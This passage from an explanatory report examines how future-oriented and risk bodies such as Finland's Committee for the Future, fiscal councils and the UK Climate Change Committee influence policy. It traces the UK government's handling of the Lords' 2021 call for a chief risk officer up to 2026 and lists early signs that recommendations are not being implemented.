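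- It can bring more people into the government's work on the future, such as opposition members, researchers and companies, and give them a reason to stay involved.
- It can make that work easier to scrutinise, because the government has to report to parliament and answer its resolutions.
- It can involve ordinary citizens, through open hearings and online consultations.

There is some evidence for each. Two former members of the committee, Jyrki Katainen and Juha Sipilä, became prime minister, and interviewees said that both continued to promote themes they had encountered there. One interviewee contrasted Finland with Sweden, where new governments have usually stopped their predecessors' foresight projects. The clearest effects are procedural, such as the ministries' larger role in the government's report on the future.

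Evidence that the committee changed policy is much weaker. Koskimaa and Raunio call its direct effects "selective at best" and report that both policymakers and outside organisations see only a weak link between foresight and public policy. Koskimaa and Raunio suggest that the committee may be most useful for big ideas that specialised ministries would miss. Public awareness of the committee is also low, which limits its ability to involve citizens.

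Most of the interviewees worked in or alongside the committee, so they had some reason to think well of it. Katainen and Sipilä may have cared about the long term before they joined. No one can observe what Finland would have done without the committee, either. To learn more, researchers could take a few of the committee's reports, ask the ministries concerned what they were planning beforehand, and check budgets and bills over the following five years. Topics the committee considered but did not choose could serve as a rough comparison.

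### What fiscal and climate councils add

Researchers can say more about fiscal councils, budget watchdogs such as Britain's OBR, because governments publish forecasts every year that can soon be checked against results. In *Strengthening Post-Crisis Fiscal Credibility*, Debrun and Kinda compared countries statistically and found better budgets and forecasts where councils had certain features, including political independence and a strong presence in public debate. Beetsma, Debrun and colleagues later found in *Independent Fiscal Councils* (2019) that countries with a council tended to have more accurate and less optimistic budget forecasts, and to keep to their fiscal rules more often.

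These findings are associations, and some of the improvement might have happened anyway, because a government that already cares about honest budgets is more likely to create a council. Still, the studies measure what governments did with their budgets, and no one has measured comparable outcomes for committees for the future.

Averchenkova, Fankhauser and Finnegan examined how members of Parliament used the work of Britain's Climate Change Committee in debates, and found that members of different parties drew on its analysis (*The influence of climate change advisory bodies on political debates*, 2021). That is a good sign for a watchdog, because an opponent cannot easily dismiss a source that both sides quote. But a member can quote the committee and then vote as the party already wanted, so mentions in debate are evidence that members use its work, not that it changes decisions.

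### The call for a chief risk officer, 2021 to 2026

Following one recommendation is the easiest way to see the gap between accepting advice and acting on it. In December 2021 the House of Lords Risk Assessment and Risk Planning Committee published *Preparing for Extreme Risks*. One of its 30 main recommendations was an Office for Preparedness and Resilience headed by a government chief risk officer (Resilience First, 2021). The office would sit outside the ministries, analyse how ready the country was, set standards and audit preparations. A standing council of experts would challenge its work. Lord Arbuthnot, opening the January 2023 debate, said independent challenge was needed to avoid complacency and groupthink (Parallel Parliament).

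The government replied on 17 March 2022. It agreed with the principle of strengthening accountability and promised to consider the office and the officer after the Covid-19 inquiry and an internal review of crisis management. It also worried that a new officer might weaken the accountability of the people who already managed each risk.

In January 2023 a Cabinet Office minister, Baroness Neville-Rolfe, told the Lords that the government had decided against a new body but was addressing "the spirit of the committee's recommendations" (Parallel Parliament). She said it had appointed a head of resilience, but two of the peers present had not known this. Later that year another peer said the first appointment was made in June (Parallel Parliament, *UK Government Resilience Framework Debate*, 2023). It can be hard for an outsider to establish even basic facts, such as when an official started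 a job.

The head of resilience had a much weaker position than the officer the Lords had wanted. In the Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy's *UK Resilience* (2023), a record of evidence taken that March, Lord Harris praised the person in the job but said she answered to two superiors. He doubted that she could get more senior officials in other ministries to take her seriously. James Ginns of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience said the government had not appointed the chief risk officer that the joint committee had also requested.

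In a December 2023 progress update, the UK Government (2023) listed achievements including the head of resilience, a new ministerial sub-committee and a Resilience Directorate separate from the crisis team. Ministers also gave Parliament their first annual statement on resilience. The government credited the separation with giving both teams more stability and capacity, but the Cabinet Office merged them again less than two years later.

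Ministers had said they were waiting for the Covid-19 inquiry, which then recommended an independent statutory body in July 2024. The government declined to create one. On 16 November 2026 a new Lords committee asked for a chief resilience officer to support a Cabinet minister, rather than to run an independent office as Parliament had wanted in 2021.

A scorecard based on the government's 2022 reply would not have shown any of this. The government accepted nine of the 30 recommendations outright, agreed with 18 in principle, refused two and left one for a later review. The success rate is 90% if agreement in principle counts as acceptance and 30% if it doesn't. The higher figure includes the recommendation for a chief risk officer, a post nobody ever held. Neville-Rolfe was in effect using the higher figure when she said that ministers had accepted nearly all the recommendations in whole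 or in part.

Other recommendations from 2021 had mixed results.

| What the Lords asked for in 2021 | Government reply in March 2022 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| A ministerial sub-committee on threats and hazards | Accepted, and already set up | Ministers announced a new one in January 2023 and "re-established" one by July 2025 |
| A new biological security strategy | Accepted, for publication in 2022 | Published in 2023 |
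| Legal status for local resilience forums, in which councils and emergency services plan together | Agreed in principle | The Lords asked for it again in November 2026 |
| A regular booklet telling the public how to prepare | Agreed with the aim of raising awareness | The government launched a campaign in 2026, and the Lords asked again for a booklet |
| Assessments looking 15 years ahead for chronic and low-likelihood risks, among others | Agreed with the principle of a wider recommendation that included this | A separate analysis of chronic risks, but no 15-year assessment of unlikely sudden ones |

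Checking on a single date is not enough to judge implementation. A scorecard would have marked the sub-committee as done in 2022, 2023 and 2025, even though each new announcement implied that the previous version had not lasted. The 15-year assessments matter most for existential risks. The government agreed in principle with a long recommendation on risk assessment and accepted many of its parts. But in the detail of its reply it kept to a horizon of up to five years, so unlikely sudden disasters were still on neither of its two lists.

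Ministers may have been right to refuse some of this advice, either because it was bad or because they could reach the same end by another route. A fairer test is whether somebody now does the work the Lords wanted done. The Cabinet Office's new standards for lead departments and its panels of outside experts are real steps towards the standards and audits the Lords described, but neither is independent of the Cabinet Office.

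### Early signs of failure

An outsider doesn't have to wait for a disaster to see that an arrangement is in trouble. Any one of the following may have an innocent explanation, but all of them are visible in public documents:

- **A reply contains no name, date or sum of money.** "Agrees with the principle" is a common form. The quickest check is to ask which minister will do what by when, and look for the answer in the reply.
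- **The government decides for itself that it has finished.** In June 2025 the UK Government marked as closed Hallett's recommendation on publishing reports about preparedness. Ministers can stop publishing after they close a recommendation, so it is worth checking that the next report appears.
- **Ministers announce the same thing twice.** A committee that has to be "re-established" had stopped working at some point, and the gap is often missing from the progress report.
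- **A deadline passes without a new one.** If the Pegasus report has not come out by the end of March 2027, winter will be over and the government will have missed its own date.
- **Nobody returns to the lessons of an exercise.** The Lords wanted checks after one, two and five years. Counting from the last day of Pegasus in October 2025, the first was due in October 2026, before the government planned to publish the full findings.
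- **The person in charge has little standing.** Warning signs include a vacancy of several months, two superiors, or a grade below the officials whom the person is supposed to challenge.
- **A new inquiry repeats an old recommendation.** This is the most telling sign, because a second group of people has looked at the evidence and found the same gap. Comparing the recommendations of two reports takes an afternoon.
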